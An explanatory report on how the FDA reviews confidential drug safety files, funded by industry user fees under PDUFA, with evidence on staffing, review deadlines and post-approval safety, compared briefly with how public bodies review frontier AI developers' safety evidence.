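# Reviewer capacity and industry fees when regulators review safety files in confidence: drug approval and frontier AI

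## What a reviewer does with a file the public cannot see

Governments let companies sell some hazardous products only after officials have checked evidence of their safety. The company nearly always produces that evidence itself, because it owns the product and runs and pays for the tests. It then submits the results to a regulator in a file. Most of the file is confidential because it contains trade secrets, private medical records or, for some technologies, details that would help someone do harm. The public therefore depends on a small number of reviewers to check the company's work. How well they check it depends on their number, expertise, time and tools, which together make up the regulator's reviewer capacity.

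The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may be sold in the United States, has the best-documented record of this kind of checking. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), it has paid for much of the work with user fees, which drug companies must pay by law. Public bodies only a few years old now receive or test safety evidence from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The FDA's practice is a benchmark for judging these newer bodies.

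### What the dossier contains and what the public gets

A company that wants to sell a new drug (the "sponsor") submits a new drug application or, for vaccines, antibodies and other biological products, a similar biologics license application. According to the FDA's 2005 white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, the application includes all the animal and human data on the drug, the sponsor's analyses of those data, and an account of how the drug behaves in the body and how it is made. The law forbids the sponsor to omit pertinent data. The sponsor also proposes a label that tells doctors what the drug is for, how to dose it and what to watch for.

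Sponsors keep changing the file after they submit it. The Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog at the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), examined 15 drugs with new active ingredients for *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003). Sponsors had amended the applications for these drugs 38 times on average.

The public saw very little of this at the time. The FDA did not publish a summary explaining the overall basis for approval for any of the 15 drugs, and it took an average of 7.6 months to post the technical material it did release. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the agency disclosed almost nothing about drugs it had turned down. The FDA now discloses more. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires it to post its own reviews of a drug with a new active ingredient within 30 days of approval, and in 2025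 it began publishing the letters in which it declines applications. It still redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it does not release individual patient records, so an outsider can read what the FDA's statistician concluded about a trial but cannot rerun the analysis unless the sponsor shares the data.

### One review from filing to decision

The FDA first has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It can refuse to file one that lacks, say, a required study. Once it files the application, it assigns a team. Chemists look at how the sponsor makes and packages the drug, and whether each batch will have the right identity, strength and purity. Pharmacologists and toxicologists evaluate the animal studies. Clinical pharmacologists work out how much of the active ingredient reaches the body and how the body distributes and eliminates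 it. Physicians evaluate the benefits and harms seen in patients and judge whether the proposed label reflects them. Statisticians examine the design of each controlled trial and the conclusions the sponsor drew from it. Microbiologists join for anti-infective drugs and injectables, and a project manager deals with the sponsor. The physician usually leads. The FDA's *Medical Review*, an archived handbook page, makes medical reviewers responsible for combining the toxicology, human pharmacology and clinical findings into a basis for the agency's action.

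Sponsors submit the databases underlying their summary tables, and reviewers run their own programs on the data. The statistician's duties in the FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* include comparing how the sponsor conducted each study with the protocol and the analysis plan, and carrying out separate analyses of safety and efficacy. The comparison matters because a sponsor can make a weak drug look strong by changing its main outcome measure after seeing the data or by dropping patients with unfavorable results.

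Reviewers and sponsors often disagree about which patients to count. Another handbook page, the FDA's *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, explains that a reviewer who disagrees with the sponsor's choice can redefine the group and test the claim again. If a sponsor leaves out people who quit a trial early, and many of them quit because of side effects, the drug will look better tolerated than it is. Only someone with the individual records can put those people back in and recompute the result. When a physician's reanalysis differs from the sponsor's analysis, the physician will usually ask the statistician to do a second one. The FDA also employs clinical data scientists, who check the integrity of the safety data and verify the safety figures in the sponsor's study reports and draft label.

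Some of the work goes beyond the file. The agency inspects the factories, and it may visit a sample of trial sites to check the accuracy of the application's data. It may also convene an advisory committee of outside experts, whose vote does not bind it. Reviewers must also judge whether the sponsor's safety assessment was broad enough, a question the FDA treats as no less critical than which side effects the sponsor observed. They can answer it only if they know what similar drugs have done.

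Each primary reviewer then writes an evaluation with conclusions and, usually, a recommendation. A secondary reviewer in the same discipline checks it. The evaluations go up through team leaders to the official who decides, either a division director or an office director depending on the type of application. The agency either approves the drug or sends a "complete response" letter, which withholds approval and lists the deficiencies.

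The FDA routinely declines to approve drugs in the first round of review. Its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives preliminary first-round approval rates for applications filed the year before of 76 percent for priority applications and 68 percent for standard ones. Further rounds can add years. The FDA declined the cell therapy Ryoncil after 8 months, declined it again 6 months into a second round, and approved it in a third, 58.6 months after the first submission. The sponsor, Mesoblast, held the file for about 39 of those months.

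The FDA commits to act on an application by a goal date, which is 10 months away for a standard review and 6 months away for a priority review. Priority review normally goes to drugs that treat serious conditions and would significantly improve on existing treatment. For biologics and drugs with new active ingredients, the clock starts only after the 60-day filing period, so the sponsor waits about 12 months from submission for a standard review and 8 for a priority one. Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug center, told Congress in *FDA User Fee Reauthorization* (2022) that 43 of the 60 novel drugs and biologics of 2021 had priority status.

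### What one review costs

Over the three years to fiscal 2025, the FDA spent an average of 7,849 staff hours on a full review of a biologic or of a drug with a new active ingredient. Other new drug applications took an average of 2,922 hours. At 2,080 paid hours a year, the larger figure equals nearly four people working on one file for a year.

Timesheet totals provide a rough check on the FDA's average review hours per application. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025), commissioned by the FDA, records 755,760 hours of direct work on original applications across the drug and biologics centers in fiscal 2024. The FDA filed 129 such applications that year, which gives about 5,900 hours each. Weighting the agency's own two averages by the same mix of applications gives about 5,700 hours, which is close, given that many reviews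 span two fiscal years.

The hours spent reviewing an application also understate how much time the agency spends learning about a drug. In 2024, original applications took only 9 percent of the drug center's PDUFA hours, while work on drugs still in human trials took twice as many. Reviewers have often been advising on a drug's trials for years by the time its dossier arrives.

The FDA spent $290.4 million reviewing 76 applications for biologics and for drugs with new active ingredients in fiscal 2024, or $3.8 million per application. That is roughly $500 per hour of review, so the total presumably includes overheads as well as salaries. The FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) divides the total into averages of $2.8 million per standard review and $4.7 million per priority review. This split is less reliable than the total because the agency has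 never tracked the cost of priority reviews separately. It assumed that compressing 10 months of work into 6 multiplies the cost by 10/6, or 1.67, and cites published research that supports a multiplier between 1.48 and 2.35.

### The AI counterpart

Frontier AI developers produce evidence that plays a similar part to a new drug application, though its form is less settled. Capability tests measure whether a model could do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Safeguard tests measure whether a skilled attacker can get past the model's refusals and the filters and monitors around it. In a risk assessment, the developer then uses these results to support a conclusion about whether it can safely release the model.

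Developers publish part of the safety file in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. They may give other parts only to a government: the details of a successful attack on the safeguards, the questions in a biological weapons test, or access to the model before release. Developers withhold some of this to protect commercial secrets, and some for the better reason that a working method for defeating a safeguard is dangerous to publish.

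The closest AI equivalent of patient-level data is the transcript, the full record of what a model did in one run of a test. A system card might report a 30 percent success rate on a set of hacking tasks, but a reader cannot tell from that number whether the model failed the rest because it lacked the skill, because a software tool broke, or because it refused to try. The transcripts often show the reason. A reviewer with access to the model can also rerun the test with better tools or more attempts, whereas an FDA reviewer cannot rerun a finished clinical trial. But a developer can change the model or its filters after the tests, so the reviewer then has to consider whether the results still apply to the product on sale.

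### Why a closed file puts more weight on its readers

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of secrecy. Suppose official reviewers catch each important error in a file with probability 0.8. If the file is open, outsiders (academics, rival companies, journalists) also read it and catch each error with probability 0.5, independently of the officials. Both groups miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, of the errors. If the file is closed, only the officials check it, and they miss 20 percent.

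| Share of errors the officials catch | Errors surviving, open file | Errors surviving, closed file |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% |

To make up for closing the file, the officials would have to halve their misses by raising their catch rate from 80 to 90 percent. The table also shows that if a body loses staff and its catch rate falls from 80 to 60 percent, an extra 10 percent of errors get through when the file is open and an extra 20 percent when it is closed. Under these assumptions, each point of the catch rate stops twice as many errors when the file is closed.

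The result depends mostly on the assumption that outsiders and officials catch errors independently. If outsiders notice only obvious errors that officials have already caught, 20 percent of errors survive whether or not the file is public. If outsiders are good at finding exactly what officials overlook, the two groups together could catch every error. The example also assumes that every error caught is fixed, that outsiders read what they are given, and that officials and companies take the same care whether or not others are watching. It leaves out any harm that publication might do. The drug system falls between the two columns, because outsiders can criticize the FDA's published reasoning after approval but don't have the records behind it.

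### Capacity, access, authority and independence

Skilled reviewers are of little use if the company sends them only a summary. Capacity is therefore distinct from access, which is what reviewers can see, and from authority, which is what they can compel or forbid. It is also distinct from independence, which is their ability to reach an unwelcome conclusion without fear for their budget, their jobs or their future cooperation with the company.

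A reviewing body can have expertise, access to the evidence, authority or independence without having the others. An FDA advisory committee has expertise and sees a good part of the evidence, but has no authority. A ministry with the legal power to block a product may employ nobody who can analyze a dataset. A testing firm hired by a developer may have excellent staff and full access, but still depend on that developer for its next contract. Academic critics are often independent but often lack access to the evidence.

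When companies pay for their own regulation, people most fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because officials can come to share an industry's outlook through long contact with it or reliance on its money. A decision that pleases a company is weak evidence of capture by itself, since patients also want good drugs quickly.

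For a body that reviews AI developers' evidence, access depends on what evidence it receives. Capacity depends on who reads that evidence, what skills they have and how much time they get. Independence depends largely on who pays for the review, and authority depends on what power the reviewers have to act.

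## The 1992 drug user fee law and what it bought

For about forty years, neither the FDA nor the drug companies wanted user fees. *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history by Woodcock and Junod written from inside the agency, traces the idea to 1951, when Congress declared that government services of value to particular recipients should pay for themselves as far as possible. Budget officials pressed the FDA to charge fees under Eisenhower, Johnson, Nixon and Reagan. Each time, the agency answered that drug review protects the public, so taxpayers should pay for it. The government's 1959 guidance, Circular A-25, supported this view by exempting services that mainly benefit the general public, and it gave the licensing of new biological products as an example. In the 1960s John Gardner, who headed the FDA's parent department, added that companies would pass the cost on to patients, which made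 fees "a highly regressive tax on food and drugs".

The FDA also had little to gain from fees. Under the circular, they went to the Treasury, so the agency would have had to collect the money without keeping it.

In a 1983 internal study, FDA officials raised the objections that critics still make. They worried that the public would suspect a conflict of interest behind any controversial decision. They expected companies that paid for reviews to exert more influence over them. They also warned that the agency would come to depend on the fees for its existence, and that a drop in applications could leave it short of money.

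Industry called fees a "tax on innovation" and objected in the 1980s that they would reduce the federal deficit without speeding up reviews. From 1985, the Reagan administration proposed every year to cut the FDA's appropriation and replace the money with fees. By the 1993 budget, the proposed fees had reached $200 million of the FDA's $971 million. Senator Ted Kennedy feared that fees would give industry control over the FDA. Congress rejected the proposal each time, but it sometimes restored the money so late that the FDA sent its employees letters warning of layoffs.

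### The bargain of 1992

By the late 1980s the average FDA drug review took 29 months, according to ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from the planning office of the FDA's parent department. AIDS activists were protesting outside the agency's headquarters. Reviewers would start on a file, then set it aside for long periods while they waited for colleagues. Companies added to the delays by submitting unfinished applications to start the review clock. Some applications had blank pages for the results of studies still under way.

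Gerald Mossinghoff, who led the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, broke the deadlock. He had come from the Patent Office, which ran entirely on fees. Woodcock and Junod report that his association agreed to support a fee law if the fees added to the FDA's existing appropriation, paid only for the review of drugs and biologics, were reasonable in size, and formed part of a long-term commitment to improve the process. Companies were persuaded partly because getting a drug approved one month sooner was worth more than the fee. Kennedy came to see slow reviews as harmful to patients and helped get the bill through Congress. President George H. W. Bush, who had campaigned on a promise of no new taxes, signed it on October 29, 1992.

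In return, the FDA agreed to clear its backlog and to work toward acting on priority applications within 6 months and standard ones within 12. Its negotiators insisted that a rejection would count as an action. They also refused to let industry hold individual reviewers to the goals.

### How the fees work

Congress sets a base amount of revenue, and the FDA adjusts it each year to reach a target. Since 2018 the agency has raised 20 percent of the target from application fees and 80 percent from program fees, which companies pay every year on approved prescription products. The slides for the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025) give the figures for fiscal 2025, when the target was $1,478.7 million:

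- Application fee = 20% of the target ÷ about 69 expected full-fee applications = $4,310,002
- Program fee = 80% of the target ÷ 2,929 expected program fees = $403,889

An application without clinical data counts as half an application and costs $2,155,001. The application fee has risen from $100,000 in 1993, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians.

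The FDA divides a fixed total among the payers, so approving another drug spreads the same sum over one more payer and does not raise the agency's revenue. BIO, a trade group that represents about 1,000 biotechnology companies and related bodies, stresses that fees never depend on the outcome of a review. That is a good answer to the simplest conflict-of-interest charge, that the FDA earns more by approving drugs, but it does not address the concern that the FDA depends on industry, whose cooperation it still needs to renew the fee program.

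By the same arithmetic, a waiver for one company raises the fee for others. The FDA charges no application fee for rare-disease ("orphan") drugs, small businesses' first applications, and some others. Companies paid the fee on 52 percent of applications in 2018 and 46 percent in 2024, so the fee is roughly twice what it would be if everybody paid.

**Adding to appropriations.** The law lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress appropriates at least a minimum amount to the agency, adjusted for inflation. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of non-fee money on drug review. These rules were meant to stop Congress from replacing appropriations with fees, as the Reagan budgets had proposed. The FDA's totals for 1993 and 2024, and the 2019 totals in *PDUFA Background and Reauthorization Process* (Kish, 2020), allow a rough check of whether the rules worked.

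| Fiscal year | Spending on the program | Share from fees | Fees | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $135 million | 7% | $9 million | $126 million |
| 2019 | $1,450 million | 71% | $1,030 million | $420 million |
| 2024 | $1,780 million | 78% | $1,390 million | $390 million |

The last two columns are calculated from the rounded shares. Between 1993 and 2024 the non-fee money roughly tripled while consumer prices slightly more than doubled, so fees did not displace the original appropriation. But they paid for about 84 percent of the program's growth. Between 2019 and 2024 the non-fee contribution fell by around $30 million before adjusting for inflation. A minimum for non-fee funding stops Congress from withdrawing its old contribution but gives it no reason to help pay for new work.

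Unlike an appropriation, the fee target can rise because companies file more applications. The FDA originally adjusted the target with a "workload adjuster", which it replaced under PDUFA VI (2018–2022) with a forecast of the staff time that future work will need. The forecast uses the timesheet data that Eastern Research Group examined. Only a sustained increase in work is supposed to raise the target.

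**Limits on spending.** Fees may pay for reviewing applications, inspecting the factories involved, related research and some monitoring of drugs after approval, but not for the agency's general work. They covered no work after approval until 2002, when PDUFA III allowed some safety work for up to two years after a drug's approval, or three for drugs with special risk requirements. The FDA's negotiators limited the fees to services that benefited companies because a court might otherwise have treated the fees as an unauthorized tax.

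The limits protect drug review at the expense of the FDA's other programs. When money is short, the agency must still spend the required minimum on review and meet its deadlines, so it cuts other programs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a "rather dramatic redistribution of personnel" as the FDA left jobs elsewhere unfilled.

**Expiry and the commitment letter.** The FDA's authority to collect fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry negotiate a commitment letter that sets out what the agency will do with the money. PDUFA VII, which runs to September 30, 2027, came with 42 goals for timely review and more than 250 other commitments. A typical goal is to act on 90 percent of a given type of application by the goal date. The letter also covered capacity, and according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals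 & the Agency*, the FDA planned to hire more than 200 staff for its review centers.

Both sides describe the letter as a matter of process. The FDA's rule for the talks is "no discussion of policy", and BIO accepts that the talks cannot change the legal standard for approval. But a deadline determines how long a reviewer has with a file, and there is separate evidence on whether that affects the safety of approved drugs.

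### Staff and speed

The FDA had the equivalent of 1,277 full-time staff on drug review in 1992 and 2,503 in 2004. Woodcock and Junod also describe a doubling of the review staff. But the FDA soon complained that companies were hiring away its best new reviewers at double the pay after about two years, just as they became productive.

The money also bought better organization. Before 1992, only two office directors in the drug center could sign an approval, and each oversaw six or seven divisions. The FDA created four new offices and gave each team a project manager to track deadlines. It bought desktop computers as well. A former deputy director recalled that in 1989 the office had two computers for 66 people.

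Median approval time for standard applications fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14.8 in 1997. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, compared submission and approval dates for 1,355 new products approved between 1980 and 2022. The median review took 26.6 months before PDUFA and 9.9 months after another law in 2012. By 2024 it had risen to 11.7 months, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. The FDA met 8 of its 10 review goals in fiscal 2025.

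Fees do not explain all of the drop in approval times. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues note in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)* that approval times were already falling by 1.7 percent a year. That trend alone would have cut them from 27 months to only about 25 by 1997, so it explains little of the early drop. The mix of drugs matters more for the later figures. About half of new drugs had some form of expedited treatment before PDUFA, and 74 percent did after 2012.

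The review clock also started later under PDUFA. Sponsors had to submit complete applications, so they finished work before filing that they used to finish during the review. If a company spends six months on that work before filing instead of after, the review is shorter but patients do not get the drug sooner. The fall in review times therefore probably overstates the gain to patients.

### Was it the number of staff or the source of the money?

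The 1992 law gave the FDA more reviewers and made drug companies pay for them. Either change could speed up approvals, because more reviewers can get through more work, and an agency that relies on companies for funding might hurry to please them.

Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and Fendrick (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, tried to separate these explanations. They estimated how approval times varied with the FDA's staffing and the applicant's characteristics, using 843 new drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, about fifteen years before the law and eight after it. If staffing explains the acceleration, approval times should be shorter when the FDA had more staff, both before and after 1992. If industry's money bought favors, one might expect the largest or most politically active companies to have gained the most.

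Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. The amount of funding for staff appeared to matter much more than its source. Larger or more politically active firms did not benefit more from PDUFA, according to the summary of the study in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a scoping review. The scoping review also cites work by Olson that fits the staffing explanation, finding that drug reviews took longer when the agency's workload was higher, even after PDUFA had increased its resources.

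Large companies get faster drug approvals on average. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested several explanations, including regulatory capture, on 766 new drugs. They attributed the advantage mainly to the FDA's familiarity with companies that apply often and its preference for the first drugs to enter a disease area.

The 3.3-month figure should not be extrapolated to all 1,226 staff added between 1992 and 2004, because it would imply a cut of 40 months, longer than the whole review used to take. The first hundred extra reviewers presumably helped far more than the twelfth hundred. The staff increase also coincided with deadlines, project managers and computers, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

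A larger limitation is that the study measured how long reviews took. It is good evidence that reviews sped up because the FDA had more staff, but much weaker evidence about whether the larger staff was as willing to refuse approval, since a well-staffed, fast agency could still be too lenient.

### Industry's seat at the table: PDUFA VIII

The negotiations for PDUFA VIII, which would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032, show how much companies shape the terms. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, was scheduled to open the first public meeting on July 14, 2025. He wanted lower fees. BIO and PhRMA, the trade group for large drug companies, asked for more predictable reviews, better communication with the agency and more attention to the first round of review.

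The FDA's talks with industry began in November 2025. *PDUFA VIII*, the agency's public log, lists 57 sessions between November 4 and January 8, 2026, twelve of them on finance. Over almost the same period, the FDA held three meetings with patient and consumer groups.

One argument was about where companies run phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people. The FDA proposed "America First" fee incentives to the steering committee, and the negotiators disagreed about whether to penalize companies that start abroad or reward those that start in the United States. They settled on a reward. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that the proposal would halve the fee for an application with data from at least one U.S. phase 1 trial begun after October 1, 2027.

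A discount for companies with a domestic trial would work much like a penalty for the others. If Congress kept the present formula and half of the full-fee applications in the 2025 example earned the discount, the FDA would have to increase the full fee from $4.3 million to about $5.7 million to raise the same total. Companies with a domestic trial would pay about $2.9 million, and the rest would pay a third more than before.

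Two other changes would require more companies to pay fees. Only companies based in the United States would qualify for the small-business waiver, and a company whose drug was exempt from the application fee as an orphan drug would pay half a fee when it first sought approval for a more common disease.

The FDA published the proposed commitment letter in August 2026. It would give companies new meetings about their factories before they apply and after an inspection, since manufacturing problems often delay drugs that could otherwise be approved. If an inspection finds problems, the FDA could extend the goal date once, by three months, to give the company time to resolve them. An outside contractor would study why applications fail in the first round. Several pilot programs would become routine, as PhRMA had asked in July 2025.

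For cell and gene therapies, the deal would shift the emphasis from adding staff to maintaining capacity. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, called it the first deal in thirty years to get "shorter, cheaper, and lighter on hiring". The lighter hiring is notable because the agency had just lost many of its staff.

The FDA obtained its changes to waivers and orphan fees, so companies did not get everything they might have wanted. But companies discussed the details with officials several times a week, and nobody else had similar access.

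### What patients and consumers could see

Patient and consumer groups have a legal right to be consulted at least monthly during the negotiations, but not to attend them. The FDA must publish minutes of each session with industry within 30 days, including the substantive proposals and any major disagreements. This improves on the rule for the PDUFA VII talks, which required publication only before the agency presented its recommendations to Congress.

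The minutes of the first sessions, on November 4, were due within 30 days, by December 4. By the end of that day the negotiators had met 27 more times, so a group that relied on the minutes could easily object to a proposal that the two sides had already revised or dropped.

On April 20, 2026, the FDA outlined the proposed agreement to the groups. According to the FDA's minutes (2026), participants asked whether the agency could hire enough people to carry out the agreement, and complained that it contained no measures of public health outcomes. They also objected that independent researchers could not attend the FDA's meetings with industry about marketed drugs. A month later the agency held a half-hour meeting to confirm that negotiations were over. The groups asked whether it would publish the proposed changes to the statute as well as the letter. The FDA's minutes (2026) record only that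 the agency would consider the request, which departed from past practice. The request mattered because the fee changes, including the discount for domestic trials, are in the statute, not the letter.

Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, found a similar pattern in earlier rounds. The Yale researchers coded the minutes of 22 public stakeholder meetings over three renewals and concluded that these were mainly listening sessions built around FDA presentations, because so little information about the parallel talks was available. They also found that 45 of the 54 participants in the PDUFA VII meetings had ties to the drug industry. Their definition of ties was broad, covering financial, leadership and collaborative relationships, and a patient group can take a company's grant and still disagree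 with it. Even so, the meetings did little to offset industry's influence.

The FDA held its public meeting on the finished proposal on September 16, 2026. The agenda in the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026) listed BIO and PhRMA officials alongside FDA officials to present the changes to drug review. Other speakers had to apply two weeks ahead, and the agency chose among them. Written comments closed on October 16. The FDA must now consider them and send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, and Congress then has until September 30 to pass a law. If Congress misses that date, the FDA loses its authority to collect the fees that pay for most of drug review. Legislators can change the deal, but they have good reason not to reopen it late in the year.

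### Rescue or dependence

Business groups argue that fees rescued a failing agency. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that 70 percent of new medicines reached other countries first before 1992, while about 70 percent now win approval first in the United States, and it credits PDUFA with the change. The fees look modest for companies. ASPE estimated that they made up between 0.5 and 2 percent of the cost of developing a new drug, complex device or preventive vaccine.

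The Chamber gives fees too much credit for the American lead. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* followed drugs approved in the United States or Europe from 2014 to 2018 and found that the FDA received 70 percent of first submissions. Median review times at five regulators ranged from 9.2 to 14.1 months, while the median delay before companies applied ranged from zero at the FDA to 18.5 months in Australia. Americans now get many drugs first largely because companies apply to the FDA first. Fast reviews may encourage that, but so do the size of the American market and its high prices.

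There is a stronger case that fees saved the review program itself. The FDA had spent years fighting for its basic appropriation, and Congress had shown no sign of paying for twice as many reviewers. Yet even former commissioners considered fees second best. At a 2007 workshop, former commissioner Frank Young asked a panel of other former commissioners whether they would rather have PDUFA or an equal appropriation. They all chose the appropriation, including David Kessler, who had negotiated the original law.

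Reformers disagree about how much to change. In 2007, 22 drug safety experts, including former editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, called on Congress to fund the FDA entirely from taxes. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* assumes the political will for that is lacking and proposes using the renewals to change the agency's priorities instead. The Yale group wants the FDA to bring in more people without industry ties. At the 2026 consultations, participants asked for evidence that fees lead to safer drugs as well as faster approvals. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit that also spoke at the July 2025 meeting, took part in those consultations.

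Defenders of the fees can cite Carpenter and colleagues' result against the claim that companies bought speed through influence. Critics can cite it too, because if the number of reviewers matters more than who pays them, Congress could replace the fees with the same amount of public money without slowing reviews. At the 2024 level that would take about $1.4 billion a year, more than three times what the program then received from other sources.

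## Do review deadlines make approved drugs less safe?

The 1992 law sped up drug reviews, mainly by paying for more reviewers, but it also gave each review a deadline. If reviewers hurry to finish on time, they may miss a danger in the file that patients discover after the drug goes on sale. Researchers inside and outside the FDA have argued for more than twenty years about whether this happens.

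Researchers judge a drug's safety by what happens after approval. The most drastic event is a safety withdrawal, when a drug leaves the market because of its risks. A milder one is a new "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. Researchers also count official safety alerts and reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. All of these measure reviewers' mistakes imperfectly. Trials before approval usually include a few thousand patients, so even a perfect review will miss a side effect that affects one patient in 20,000.

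### Counting withdrawals

GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), an audit requested by Senator Kennedy's committee, compared the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the law. The auditors grouped drugs by approval year, first into four-year periods and then into eight-year ones. The table gives their results, along with four-year counts and a 1985–1988 rate calculated from the published rates and the list of withdrawn drugs.

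| Years of approval | New drugs approved | Withdrawn for safety | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 91 | 4 | 4.4% |
| 1989–1992 | 102 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1993–1996 | 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 1997–2000 | 131 | 7 | 5.3% |
| *1985–1992 (before the law)* | 193 | 6 | 3.1% |
| *1993–2000 (after the law)* | 259 | 9 | 3.5% |

The withdrawal rate more than tripled under the user fee program when measured from 1993, but it had fallen from a similarly high level since 1985, so it changed little over the whole period. The 1997–2000 figure also depends heavily on one year, because the FDA approved five of the seven withdrawn drugs in 1997. It reviewed those five under the original goals, since Congress did not renew the law, with its shorter deadlines, until that November.

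The increase in the eight-year comparison depends on a single drug. One of the nine withdrawals after 1992, the diet drug Redux, did not contain a new active ingredient. The GAO included it because it left the market together with a related drug, Pondimin. Without Redux, the later rate would have been 3.09 percent, just below the earlier 3.11 percent. On the other hand, drugs approved in 1999 or 2000 had been on sale for only a year or two when the auditors counted withdrawals. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, and adding it to the original nine raises the later rate to 3.9 percent.

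The FDA told the GAO that the eight-year comparison showed no real increase and that the four-year groups contained too few withdrawals to be meaningful. The GAO acknowledged that small numbers affect the rates but maintained that both comparisons showed a rise. The FDA had the stronger argument. Berndt and colleagues also found in 2005 that the proportion of new drugs withdrawn had not changed after 1992, and the FDA's drug center and the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development reported similar results that year. But Wolfe (2014), in the *BMJ*, cited newer research that found more withdrawals and black-box warnings after the law.

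A longer series gives more events to count, but it can't remove the other differences between the two eras. American pharmacists filled 1.9 billion prescriptions in 1992 and 3.1 billion in 2001, so a rare side effect had more chances to appear. Americans were also increasingly the first to get new drugs, so fewer problems were discovered abroad beforehand.

Whether a drug is withdrawn also depends on the alternatives. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. The antibiotic Raxar left the market after relatively few reports of harm because doctors already had alternatives. Slow review did not guarantee safety either. The FDA spent 26 months reviewing Omniflox and 27 reviewing Manoplax. It approved both in 1992, and both were withdrawn by the end of 1993.

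Three of the withdrawn drugs were approved almost exactly at the 6- and 12-month deadlines of the time. Rezulin took 6.0 months, Raxar 11.9 and the cholesterol drug Baycol 12.0. Three drugs are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that comparing drugs approved close to their deadlines with other drugs would be better than comparing eras.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared two groups of drugs approved under the user fee program: those approved shortly before their deadlines and those approved at other times. Fourteen percent of the near-deadline drugs later received a black-box warning or left the market, compared with 3 percent of the others.

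FDA officials then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had "missed a whole bunch" of them. He released the raw data with a 151-page memo. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates for 1993 to 2005 were 15 percent for the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent for the 226 others.

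After the correction, the near-deadline rate was still three times the other rate, down from nearly five times. The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. If closer inspection removed five of the 13, the near-deadline rate would fall to 9 percent. With so few events, the main result depends on how a handful of drugs are classified.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first checked whether deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals, using 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved.

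For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the chance of approval was eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, approvals of these drugs did not peak in month six. For standard drugs, a peak appeared at month 12 under the original deadline and moved to month 10 when the deadline did, although the drop after month 10 was not statistically significant. Because the peak moved with the deadline, it is hard to explain by anything else.

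They then looked at the safety records of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They counted a drug as near-deadline if the FDA approved it in the deadline month or the month before. Their models adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the company's previous approvals and the number of drugs already available for the same disease. The ranges in this table are calculated from the published standard errors.

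| Later event | Odds for near-deadline drugs, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety withdrawal | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and for rare events they are close to the chance itself. Drugs approved near their review deadlines also had about 70 percent more safety alerts. The estimated increase in withdrawals is large, but so imprecise that the data fit a modest increase nearly as well as an enormous one. The link between near-deadline approval and discontinued dosage forms could easily be due to chance.

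Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage occurs at the end of the review, when the FDA and the company settle the label. The HHS Office of Inspector General had reported in 2003 that the agency would "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". On this account, a rushed reviewer who is right to approve a drug may still get the dose wrong or leave out a warning that the FDA later has to add. Advisory committees might catch such errors, but the FDA consulted them on a smaller share of drugs once it had deadlines. It also seemed to consult them less often on near-deadline drugs than on others, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

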